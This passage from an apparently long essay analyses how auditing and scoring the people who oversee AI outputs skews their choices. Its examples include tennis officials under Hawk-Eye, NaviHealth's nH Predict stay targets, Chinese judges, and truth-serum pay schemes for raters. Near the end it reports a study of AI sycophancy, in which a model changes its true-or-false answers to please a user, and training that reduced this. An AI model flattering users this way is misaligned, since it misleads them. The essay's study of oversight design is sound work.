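p > r / (r + a)

If the bank checks every override and audits 5% of approvals, r is 1 and a is 0.05, so the threshold is 1/1.05, or about 95%. Suppose 100 drafts each have an 80% chance of being bad. A reviewer who accepts them all makes about 80 mistakes, and the audit finds about four. A reviewer who rejects them all makes about 20 mistakes, and the bank finds every one. The second reviewer loses about five times as many points despite making a quarter as many mistakes.

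Reversing the audit rates leads to needless rejection. If the bank checks every approval and 5% of rejections, the threshold for rejecting a draft falls to about a 5% chance that it is bad. Given 100 drafts that each have a 10% chance of being bad, a self-protecting reviewer rejects them all. About 90 of those drafts are good, but the bank will catch only four or five of these wrongful rejections. Had the reviewer accepted all 100, the bank would have caught all of the roughly ten mistakes.

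| Share of overrides checked | Share of approvals checked | The reviewer rejects if the chance of a bad output is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 17% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so checking 10% of approvals and 10% of overrides also gives a threshold of 50%. But 50% is the right threshold only if the two mistakes do equal harm. If sending a bad reply does ten times as much harm as discarding a good one, the bank should want reviewers to reject any draft with more than a 9% chance of being bad (1/11). Penalties could in principle make up for unequal audit rates. With every override checked and 5% of approvals audited, the penalty for a detected wrongful approval would have to be 20 times the penalty for a wrongful rejection to lower the threshold to 50%, and 200 times to lower it to 9%.

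Even a correct override can make extra work for the reviewer, who may have to write a new draft, fill in a form or persuade a supervisor. If the reviewer minds this work as much as losing c points, the threshold becomes (r + c) / (r + a). Once c is larger than a, the threshold is above 100%, and the reviewer never rejects anything, even when certain that the output is bad. At an audit rate of 5%, a c of just over a twentieth of a penalty is enough. An employer that counts every override against the reviewer, right or wrong, has the same effect.

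Requiring a supervisor to approve each override raises c in this way. The supervisor may stop some bad overrides, but the employer's records will show only the requests that reviewers thought worth making. A low refusal rate could mean that the supervisor is generous or that reviewers have stopped asking.

The formula assumes that the reviewer cares only about points. If the reviewer also minds every mistake, detected or not, as much as losing a point, the threshold at the bank's original audit rates drops from 95% to 66%, which still favours accepting. The formula also assumes that auditors always recognise a good override. If they wrongly judge more than one in 20 good overrides to be mistakes, rejecting is never the safer choice at these rates.

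Voters in Pennsylvania noticed some mistakes by elected judges more than others. Reviewers face a similar imbalance, but their employer creates it, often unintentionally. Checking every override seems prudent because each one departs from a system the employer has paid for.

### When rejecting takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* tested the effect of extra work on 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online. Each person looked at ten tables from company reports. Next to each table was a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, which the screen attributed to an AI. The participant had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand to control the mistakes, and experts had already settled the right answers.

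The researchers randomly varied three things:

- Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 that everyone received.

The results cover the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

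People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, as the threshold formula predicts when overriding takes more effort. The researchers describe this as a weak tendency to underreport errors. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the correction requirement (68% against 66%), though a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics showed no difference. The abstract presents the requirement as a problem, which fits the missed errors but not the overall accuracy.

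An employer might still have good reason to avoid the rule. If a wrong figure could mislead investors and a needless correction only requires a second look, 68% accuracy with more missed errors may be worse than 66% with fewer. The researchers suggest having one group judge the AI's figures and another correct the ones the first group rejects, so that nobody makes more work for themselves by finding a mistake.

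The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small, since a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence on average, or about 4% of the basic pay. Some of the task was also too hard for extra effort to help. Participants caught 82% of figures with a misspelling or swapped digits, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for reporting emissions, apparently because many didn't understand the rules well enough.

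We can learn little from this result about scoring that weights one kind of mistake more heavily, because the bonus treated both kinds equally. Participants who wanted the bonus had a reason to be more careful, but no reason to lean towards accepting or rejecting. To test whether scoring shifts the threshold for accepting an output, researchers would pay one group mainly for avoiding wrong acceptances and another mainly for avoiding wrong rejections.

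Seeing three right or three wrong figures at the start didn't change how people treated the rest. Their existing attitudes mattered more. Among people surveyed a week earlier, those with a favourable view of AI and automation accepted more wrong figures. This is a correlation, but it suggests that two reviewers under the same audit rates may behave quite differently because they start with different beliefs about how often the AI is wrong.

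### Umpires whom a machine could overrule

In most workplaces, it is hard to study how people react to being overruled, because nobody knows for certain which decisions were right. Professional tennis is an exception because a camera system called Hawk-Eye records where each ball lands, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. From 2006, players at many tournaments could use it to challenge an official's call. A screen in the stadium then showed where the ball had landed, so the whole crowd could see if the official had been wrong.

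*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' first calls in 109 men's singles matches without these challenges and 589 matches with them. Hawk-Eye had recorded the balls in both groups, so the researchers could judge every call by the same standard, whether or not a player challenged it. Although the officials were checked by a machine rather than checking one, they had to choose, as a reviewer does, between two mistakes with different consequences.

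If an official calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows it was out, the correction settles who won the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether the other player could have returned the ball, and then either award the point or replay it. Players can dispute that decision too.

Officials shifted towards the mistake that was easier to correct. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share that officials wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, according to the study's November 2026 revision. Among balls equally close inside the line, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. The table covers all calls within 100 millimetres of the line and does not adjust for differences between the matches.

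| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First calls, without challenges | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| First calls, with challenges | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Left after challenges | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

After adjustment, the overall rate of first-call mistakes fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance. So officials don't seem to have become careless knowing that a machine would catch their errors. But for the hardest calls, on serves that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%.

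Detection rates alone can't explain the change. Challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so if both corrections had been equally unpleasant, officials should have started calling more balls out. For them to call more balls in instead, an overturned "out" call would have to be at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as an overturned "in" call, according to the threshold formula. That seems plausible, given the argument that can follow an overturned "out" call.

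Officials may also have learned from the replays that they had been calling too many close balls out. Before challenges were introduced, they wrongly called balls out more often than in, and afterwards the two mistakes were almost equally common. Their behaviour during matches fits both learning and a dislike of the dispute. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call, officials moved away from that type of mistake on later close balls. Their reaction was about nine percentage points stronger after an overturned "out" call than after an overturned "in" call, which fits a dislike of the dispute somewhat better than learning alone.

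The tournaments didn't adopt challenges at random, and most of the matches without them came earlier. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the gap between the changes on the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer statistically significant. A leading official told them that umpires had received no instruction to call more balls in. Hawk-Eye's data didn't count toward officials' formal grades for the first couple of years. If public correction caused the shift, it did so without a score, much as the six-month list sped up American judges whose jobs and pay were safe.

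A change in the kinds of mistakes people make can matter more than a change in the number. Almog and colleagues calculated that if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call, a prediction of Hawk-Eye's benefits based on officials' old mistakes will be too high. An employer planning to audit its reviewers could make the same error by assuming they will keep making their current mistakes.

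### Targets for staying close to an algorithm

The American company NaviHealth went further than checking overrides. It gave staff a target for how closely their patients' nursing home stays should match an algorithm's predictions, Ross and Herman (2023) reported in a series for the health news outlet STAT. NaviHealth managed rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance that taxpayers fund for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, had bought the company in 2020.

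The algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with a database of six million earlier patients and predicted how many days of care the patient would need. A case manager, often a trained therapist, ran the algorithm and followed the patient's progress. The case manager could ask for a longer stay or recommend that payment stop. One of NaviHealth's physicians made the final decision, so a case manager who disagreed with the prediction needed the physician's approval.

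Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days for 2022, and under 1% for 2023. NaviHealth added up the days across a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten people, they could stay 101 days in all. Patients who went home early or returned to hospital made room for others to stay longer.

The allowance was still tiny. Suppose a case manager has 27 patients and the algorithm predicts 17 days for each, or 459 days in total. A 1% margin allows between four and five extra days for the whole group. Nursing home representatives described a case to the US Senate in which the algorithm predicted a stay of about 13 days, but the patient needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. That patient alone would need more than three times the whole group's allowance.

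A case manager could miss such a target even if the algorithm was right on average and every decision was correct, because people recover at different speeds. If the stays patients need typically differ from the prediction by about eight days in either direction, the total for 27 patients will typically be off by about 42 days. The case manager would then miss the target nearly half the time by chance. The surest way to meet it would be to end some stays early.

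Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her for missing performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her workload. She and the other case managers interviewed said that when they dared to request longer stays, most of their requests failed.

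UnitedHealth said it was false that NaviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It said that medical directors made these decisions under Medicare's rules. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several measures and didn't apply to any individual patient's care. Missing it would lead supervisors to look into why.

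These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a physician can make every final decision and still see few requests for longer stays if the target discourages case managers from sending them. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence for its effects comes mainly from a handful of former employees and doesn't show how many patients lost care because of it. Some of these employees found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it. The algorithm had a real problem to address, since nursing homes had for decades made money by keeping patients longer than necessary.

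### What courts have and haven't decided

Judges have ruled against insurers in cases that involved the algorithm. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, lost coverage for her nursing home on day 17, after the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative", Ross and Herman reported. Another judge ordered full payment for Dolores Millam, who couldn't put weight on her broken leg when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. Both rulings were about whether the patient needed care, not how NaviHealth scored its staff, and the care was in 2019 and 2020, before the targets in the documents.

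The main lawsuit began in November 2023, when the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth on behalf of a larger group. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of the review its policies promised. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) argues that members therefore paid too much for their insurance. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that Optum, UnitedHealth's health services division, has said that the tool is a guide that isn't used to make coverage decisions, and that the suit "has no merit".

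The complaint is also the source of the widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower.

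The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If that is right, if appeals were the only way a wrongful denial came to light, and if supervisors questioned every extension, the threshold formula gives 99.8%, so a case manager would have to be almost certain that a patient needed more time before it became safe to request an extension. Even a successful appeal may not have counted as a sign of error. Former case managers told Ross and Herman that when patients appealed, supervisors asked why the patients hadn't been ready to go home.

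The court hasn't yet decided whether these allegations are true. In February 2025 it let claims for breach of contract continue, as Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*. It held that federal law blocked several state-law claims, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories. If those documents include personnel records, they could show whether case managers who asked for more extensions received worse evaluations.

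A trial is at least a year away. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. On 1 September, the same court (2026) let UnitedHealth add a new defence, gave the plaintiffs more time for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

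### Chinese judges and AI

China's Supreme People's Court emphasises in its 2026 work report that AI remains auxiliary and that judges keep sole judicial responsibility, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor. Under lifelong accountability, a judge could therefore have to answer many years later for an error that an AI tool introduced. Asking a higher court or a committee was attractive partly because somebody else had then approved the answer, and an AI tool doesn't offer that protection.

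Sole responsibility doesn't by itself favour accepting or rejecting the AI's suggestions. If a court is as likely to find a mistake the judge copied from the AI as one the judge made by departing from it, r equals a, and a self-protecting judge should choose whichever answer seems more likely to be right. Accepting the AI's suggestion would become safer if court leaders could see each departure and asked judges to explain only those decisions. The work report promotes a unified platform for supervising every case from beginning to end, but it doesn't show that anyone uses the platform to look for departures.

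At Court T, reviewers punish visible slips more readily than disputed readings of the law. A busy judge in a court like this might check the names in an AI draft carefully but accept its legal reasoning without checking it.

The work report's statement establishes who answers for a ruling but doesn't show how that responsibility affects judges' use of AI. American bail decisions give some reason to doubt that formal responsibility keeps judges independent. Almog and colleagues cite Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), which found that a lenient recommendation changed judges' bail decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk stayed the same. One explanation is that the recommendation protected a judge's reputation if a released defendant caused trouble. Chinese judges may get less protection of this kind, because their courts can punish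 them for errors whatever the AI recommended. If courts kept each AI draft alongside the final ruling, researchers could check whether judges changed more of the drafts after a colleague lost points for a mistake that came from one.

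## Which ways of scoring overseers distort their judgment least?

An employer that stopped scoring its overseers would avoid these distortions, but it would have little protection against people who don't do the work. In September 2026 Cox reported for 404 Media that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI to do their work. One contractor called this "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which hires some of these contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

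### What goes wrong without scores

A rater who uses a chatbot to do the rating gives the developer the chatbot's preferences instead of a person's. If several raters use the same chatbot, they will also share its mistakes, yet score very highly on agreement with each other.

Sabotage may do less damage than it seems. If honest raters pick the better answer 80% of the time and a tenth of all raters click at random, overall accuracy falls to 77%. If that tenth deliberately pick the answer they think is worse, it falls to 74%. The saboteur whom Cox interviewed doubted that one person made much difference among hundreds, but that is less reassuring when only one person rates each item.

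Most bad ratings probably involve no ill will. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that tired or inexpert raters will guess to save effort if nobody monitors them. They cite research that found more than 20% noise in many preference datasets, though some of that is presumably honest disagreement.

Standards can also drift. A rater who spends a month grading poor answers may start to find mediocre ones impressive without noticing. To detect this, an employer needs something fixed for comparison, such as an item the rater graded a month earlier.

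Checking for fraud has drawbacks too. The contractors who look for cheating on OpenAI's projects are instructed not to use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, and not to tell suspects why they are suspected. This secrecy makes cheating harder to hide. But the warning signs include fast work and AI-style punctuation, and an honest rater who works quickly and often uses dashes can't answer an accusation without knowing the grounds for it.

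### Gold questions that raters can challenge

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a gold question must have an answer that is certain and must look like an ordinary item. If people split evenly over a question, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the rater thought about it or guessed.

Employers need to be certain of the correct answers, so they tend to choose easy questions, which are weak evidence of how carefully a rater handles hard ones. It is better to use a hard question whose correct answer is easy to verify, like the one about the polished answer with a wrong date.

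Liu, Cai and colleagues instead suggest choosing test questions from the items on which an existing reward model is most confident, then having experts filter them. On the tenth of items where it was most confident, the reward model matched the human labels more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. They then tested such questions on 90 people recruited online, alongside obvious traps that told people which answer to select. For each type of question, they compared the accuracy on ordinary items of people who got every test question right with that of people who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the questions chosen with the reward model, so these were better at telling good raters from poor ones. The comparison doesn't show that the questions made anyone more careful.

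Using a reward model to choose the questions could also preserve the model's faults. If it favours long answers, some of the gold answers will wrongly favour them too, and raters who correctly prefer the shorter answer will fail those questions.

A longer test can even reduce raters' effort. In Liu, Cai and colleagues' theory, a rater who earns a bonus for passing will make less effort as the test becomes more precise, letting their accuracy fall towards the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and a rater wants a 95% chance of passing. With 20 gold questions, the rater has to be accurate about 90% of the time, because a little bad luck could make them fail. With 100 questions, about 86% is enough, and with 1,000, about 82%.

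The employer can raise the pass mark or pay a little for every correct answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared these kinds of pay by how far the employer falls short of what it could achieve if it saw the rater's effort directly. Checking four times as many items cuts this shortfall to about a quarter when pay rises steadily with the score, but only to about half when the rater gets a single bonus for passing. These are theoretical results for large numbers of checks, not findings from a trial with paid raters.

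If there are too few gold questions, raters can learn to recognise them or tell each other which ones they are. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred. An employer that also pays for agreement may need far more, because gold questions may have to make up over a third of the work before raters earn more by answering honestly.

Letting raters challenge the gold answer would protect the rater who caught the wrong date that the question's author missed. A successful challenge should restore the rater's points and correct the question for everyone else. If raters risk nothing by challenging, they may dispute every point they lose. Colleagues who decide the challenges may be as lenient as the reviewers at Court T. The employer could give disputed items to someone who sees neither the rater's name nor the existing answer.

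### Auditing approvals and overrides alike

An employer may be able to remove much of the distortion in reviewers' judgment without doing more audits, by choosing decisions to audit at random. Suppose a team approves 950 AI outputs in a month and overrides 50. Checking every override and 5% of approvals takes about 98 checks and makes it safer for a reviewer to approve any output that is less than 95% likely to be bad. If the same number of checks were drawn at random from all 1,000 decisions, they would cover about 93 approvals and five overrides, and approving would be safer only when the output was less than 50% likely to be bad.

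Five overrides are too few to show whether the team's overrides are generally sound. The employer could still examine all 50 to correct mistakes, but score only those selected by the random draw. Reviewers would have to trust the employer not to score the rest. If a bad approval does more harm than a needless override, the employer can keep the audit rates equal and raise the penalty for a bad approval in proportion.

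Auditing acceptances and overrides equally won't remove the pressure to accept if overriding still takes more work. An employer that demands a written reason for every override could instead ask for reasons on a random sample of all decisions. Auditors should also judge the output before they learn what the reviewer decided, or they may lean towards that decision.

Auditing preferences is much harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many items an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully attentive rater from one who sometimes guesses. In three of four datasets, where most of the choices were close, the expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 items per rater. The fourth dataset had clearer choices and required far fewer. These figures are optimistic because they assume the expert knows the true share of people who prefer each answer, which no real expert does.

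If a rater produces 1,000 ratings a week, assessing the rater weekly could mean checking several hundred of them. An employer with enough experts to do that could have them do the rating instead, but someone would then need to check the experts' ratings.

### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose repeating some items and checking whether the rater gives the same answer. Let η be the share of items to which the rater pays full attention, and δ the chance that even an attentive rater effectively picks at random the second time. The rater will then repeat an answer with probability:

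1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 10%, a fully attentive rater repeats 95% of answers, and one who guesses on a fifth of items repeats 86%. Checking their answers against an expert's separates the two much less clearly on close questions. If 70% of people prefer one answer and the expert has the same 70% chance of preferring it, the attentive rater will match the expert 58% of the time and the rater who sometimes guesses will match 56.4% of the time.

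Real people may be less consistent than this. If δ is 50%, the attentive rater repeats 75% of their answers and the other rater repeats 70%, but even that 5-point gap is about three times as large as the gap from the expert's check.

Scoring raters on how consistently they answer repeated items doesn't reward them for guessing a colleague's opinion, which is a large advantage over agreement scores. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, and one who secretly uses a chatbot might be too. A rater who recognises an item may repeat the old answer despite having second thoughts. Dropping inconsistent raters can also bias the results, as it did in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

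### Grading the reasons

An employer can also score how a rater reached an answer. In the example with the wrong date, a rater would earn credit for naming the claims they had checked, whichever answer they chose. This lets raters with unusual opinions earn full marks.

The experiments on process accountability give this approach some support. In the forecasting tournament, process accountability led to slightly less accurate forecasts than outcome accountability but more useful explanations. A developer might accept that tradeoff if it wants written critiques rather than only the right choice.

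Raters can also tailor their reasons to the grader. If graders reward long explanations, raters will write long ones, and a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation in seconds. Graders short of time may score what they can count, much as the Shaanxi court rules counted misspellings. Hiding the rater's final choice from the grader would help, because a grader who agrees with the choice may be generous about the reasoning. Varying the graders would make their views harder to guess, and Lerner and Tetlock found that people tend to think harder when they don't know their audience's views.

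### Paying for honest confidence

Raters usually have to choose between two answers even when they are only slightly more confident in one. An employer could ask how confident they are, but would then have to set pay so that raters expect to earn the most by answering honestly. A pay formula that does this is called a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a rater is 70% sure that answer B is better, and the employer will later learn which answer was right. The obvious scheme pays a dollar times the probability the rater gave to the right answer. Saying 70% then earns 58 cents on average, but saying 100% earns 70 cents, so the scheme rewards exaggeration.

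The Brier score from the forecasting tournament, where lower is better, removes the reason to exaggerate. This rater can expect:

| Stated confidence in B | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.60 |

The honest figure gives the best score, and the same is true for any other level of confidence.

A bonus can undo this. If the employer pays only for Brier scores below 0.1 on an item, a rater who honestly says 70% cannot earn the bonus even when B is right. The rater has to claim at least 78% to have a chance. Rewarding only the top performers has a similar effect, since raters who guess boldly are more likely to finish first.

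A proper scoring rule also needs an answer to score against. If that answer is an auditor's opinion, the rater scores best by predicting that opinion, as in the yes-man theory. Proper scoring rules therefore suit questions that someone can settle independently, such as whether a program works.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Prelec proposed a method in 2004 for questions that nobody can settle. In his Bayesian truth serum, each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the other raters will choose each option. An answer scores well if it is more common than the raters predicted. The formula for this part of the score is:

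ln(share who chose the answer / share that raters predicted)

The predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose all the raters predict that 15% will choose B, but 30% do. Each rater who chose B scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. The other 70% chose A, compared with a predicted 85%, so each of them scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The minority scores better, although an ordinary agreement score would have favoured the majority.

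Raters also lose points for poor predictions. An exact prediction scores zero, and a prediction of 15% in this example scores −0.07.

The method works because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of item. On the first kind, 40% of people prefer B, and on the second, 10% do. Raters know this but can't tell which kind they are looking at. A rater who prefers B should suspect the item is of the first kind and expect 34% of the others to choose B. A rater who prefers A should expect only 22%. Each therefore thinks the group as a whole will underestimate how common their own opinion is.

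This table gives the average reward for each possible report if everyone else in a large group is honest. The last column is for the peer truth serum, a simpler method in which raters make no predictions. It rewards raters for matching a colleague but divides the reward by how common the answer usually is, which here is 75% for A and 25% for B.

| Real preference | Report | Matching a colleague | Bayesian truth serum | Peer truth serum |
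| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 0.78 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| A | B | 0.22 | −0.33 | 0.88 |
| B | A | 0.66 | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| B | B | 0.34 | 0.17 | 1.36 |

Under simple matching, a rater who prefers B should report A. Under either truth serum, both kinds of rater do best to be honest.

The calculation assumes a common prior, meaning that all raters start with the same beliefs about what people think. Raters from different countries or professions may start with different beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls this assumption the biggest barrier to using peer prediction, the wider family of methods that score people against one another. It proves that, in its own version of the method, a large and diverse pool can make up for different starting beliefs.

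The Bayesian truth serum also depends on how many people rate each item. If five people rate an item and the predicted share for B is 15%, a single vote for B scores 0.29, but it scores 0.98 if one other person also chooses B. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues note that the mathematics relies on large samples, while earlier research had tested the method only in small experiments. Developers commonly collect only a few ratings per item, so they would have to change their projects considerably to use the method.

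The method also requires that raters don't collude. If they all agree to choose A and predict that half will choose it, each earns 0.69 points for a surprisingly common answer and loses 0.69 for a bad prediction. In the usual version, all raters' points always add up to zero, so they can't raise their total by colluding. But raters who all choose A without reading anything can still earn as much on average as careful, honest raters. A smaller group could also collude to gain points at the other raters' expense.

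Even if all these conditions hold, some raters may have no real opinion to report, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn. A reward for honesty can't improve their answers unless it also gets them to think.

### Do truth serums work on people?

The evidence from people is mixed. The best result for the peer truth serum comes from a device-counting experiment by Faltings and colleagues, in which workers were paid a larger bonus for matching a peer on an unexpected count. They reported accuracy gains of up to 80%, but the task had a true answer, and they didn't randomly assign workers to payment schemes.

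In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had people play a repeated game in real time under other forms of peer prediction. The players learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing, even in versions designed to discourage this. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than gaming the system.

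The Bayesian truth serum itself had a careful test in Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, whose plan a journal approved in advance. They set out to recruit 700 people in Britain and asked them to respond to seven statements, on subjects such as torture and free choice, on a seven-point scale. They divided the participants at random into four groups:

- people who received only the basic payment of £1.15
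- people who could also earn extra money
- people who predicted others' answers but had no chance of a bonus
- people under the truth serum, who made predictions and could earn a bonus if their scores were in the top third

Answers under the truth serum didn't differ significantly from those of people who were simply paid, and an earlier positive result by Schoenegger failed to replicate. There was weak evidence that predicting other people's answers by itself changes the answers people give. If so, a developer who asks raters what others think might introduce a new distortion by drawing the raters' own answers towards the crowd or away from it.

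These results don't rule out small effects. Schoenegger and Verheyen also told participants that an algorithm would reward truthful answers but didn't explain the formula, so they mainly tested whether people respond to that promise. The other participants may have had little reason to lie. A fairer test for AI raters would start with people who are already scored on agreement and so rewarded for hiding their opinions.

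The bonus for the top third could also weaken the incentive to be honest. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantees of honesty concern a rater's average score. These guarantees can fail when pay doesn't rise in proportion to the score, as with a bonus for passing a threshold, or when the rater doesn't value each extra dollar equally. They want a scoring method that gives honest raters at least as good a chance as anyone else of clearing any threshold. They found that no existing method does this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two answers.

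People may also trust a simpler method more. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) let people bet on whether the share of "yes" answers would be higher or lower than earlier expectations. For example, if a platform announced that 25% of raters usually prefer the shorter answer, a rater who preferred it in a particular case would bet that the share was above 25% this time. The method led people to pay for information before answering in one experiment, and to reveal what they had learned in another.

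### Truth serums for AI models

AI developers can use the same formulas to train models without human answers. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried this on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They had a model answer each true-or-false question many times, with a user's opinion stated in the prompt. Each time, the model also predicted what its other answers would be, and the Bayesian truth serum determined its reward.

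After training, the model changed 4% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the score for predictions, the improvement disappeared. The peer truth serum also worked, even though it involves no predictions, but two other peer prediction methods didn't. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers explains why some methods worked and others didn't, but they call this a conjecture because they compared only four methods on one dataset.

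This success is weak evidence that the method would work with human raters. Every response came from the same model and the same prompt, so the researchers could treat the responses as sharing a common prior. They could also generate as many as they needed. The method draws out the model's existing judgments, so it can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

### Feedback without pay, and ranges without ranks

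A simpler way to stop overseers chasing points is to pay them a fixed wage and use the checks only to tell them what they got wrong. They then have no financial reason to report a false opinion. They may also put in almost as much effort, since a small accuracy bonus made no meaningful difference to people checking emissions figures.

But people can respond strongly to feedback alone, as the tennis officials and the judges on the six-month list seem to have done. A rater who learns that most colleagues preferred A may start to prefer it too. Feedback should therefore explain the mistake ("the date in the second paragraph is wrong") instead of reporting how many people disagreed.

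Raters will also ignore a promise that scores don't count if they see low scorers dropped from the next project. An employer that wants to dismiss people for fraud could check for fraud separately, using a published standard, and exclude honest disagreements from that check.

Acceptable ranges, which China's courts now use for some indicators, are meant to end competition for first place. A reviewer whose override rate is inside the range gains nothing by raising or lowering it. But the range has to allow for chance. Suppose that 5% of an AI system's outputs are bad and a perfect reviewer overrides exactly those. With a range of 3% to 8% and 100 outputs a month, that reviewer's override rate will fall outside the range in about 18% of months. A reviewer who has made only two overrides by the last day of the month might reject a good output to reach three.

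Setting an acceptable range for a score distorts judgment less if a score outside the range only prompts a closer look at the cases, and if neither end of the range counts as better. China's Supreme People's Court announced in October 2025 that seven of its indicators were within their reasonable ranges and five had "exceeded expectations". That second category gives courts in the middle of a range a reason to keep trying to move their scores toward the better end.

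### Choosing a design for the job

| Design | Distortion it may reduce | Distortion it may add | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard gold questions, open to challenge | Carelessness; hiding an unpopular but correct answer | Copying the question writer's mistakes; effort that settles at the pass mark | A test of 90 raters, without challenges |
| Random audits at equal rates | Accepting or rejecting outputs to avoid blame | Too few checks on rare decisions | Mostly theory |
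| Repeated items | Carelessness, with no reward for conforming | Shortcuts that look like steady judgment | Calculations using real preference data |
| Graded reasons | Guessing the majority's answer | Writing to please the grader | Mixed results from other kinds of work |
| Proper scoring rules | False certainty | Predicting the auditor | Sound mathematics; use in forecasting |
| Truth serums | Hiding a minority opinion | Collusion; answers changed by the prediction task | Mixed results with people |
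| Feedback without pay | Strategic agreement | Less reason to work hard; conformity can continue | Indirect |
| Ranges instead of rankings | Racing to improve a number | Adjusting decisions to stay in range | Chinese courts, where competition returned |

The best way to score raters depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have their own authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a model should behave. Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into parts and treating each according to the role that fits it.

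Suppose raters are judging a chatbot's answer to a question about a new tax. The company decides whether the answer follows its style guide, so gold questions are a fair test of that judgment. Whether the tax rate in the answer is correct depends on evidence, so a rater could state a confidence level that the employer later scores against the tax code. The raters themselves may be the ones to decide whether the answer is too blunt. The employer can check that they read it, perhaps by repeating the item a few weeks later, but has no right answer to mark their opinion against.
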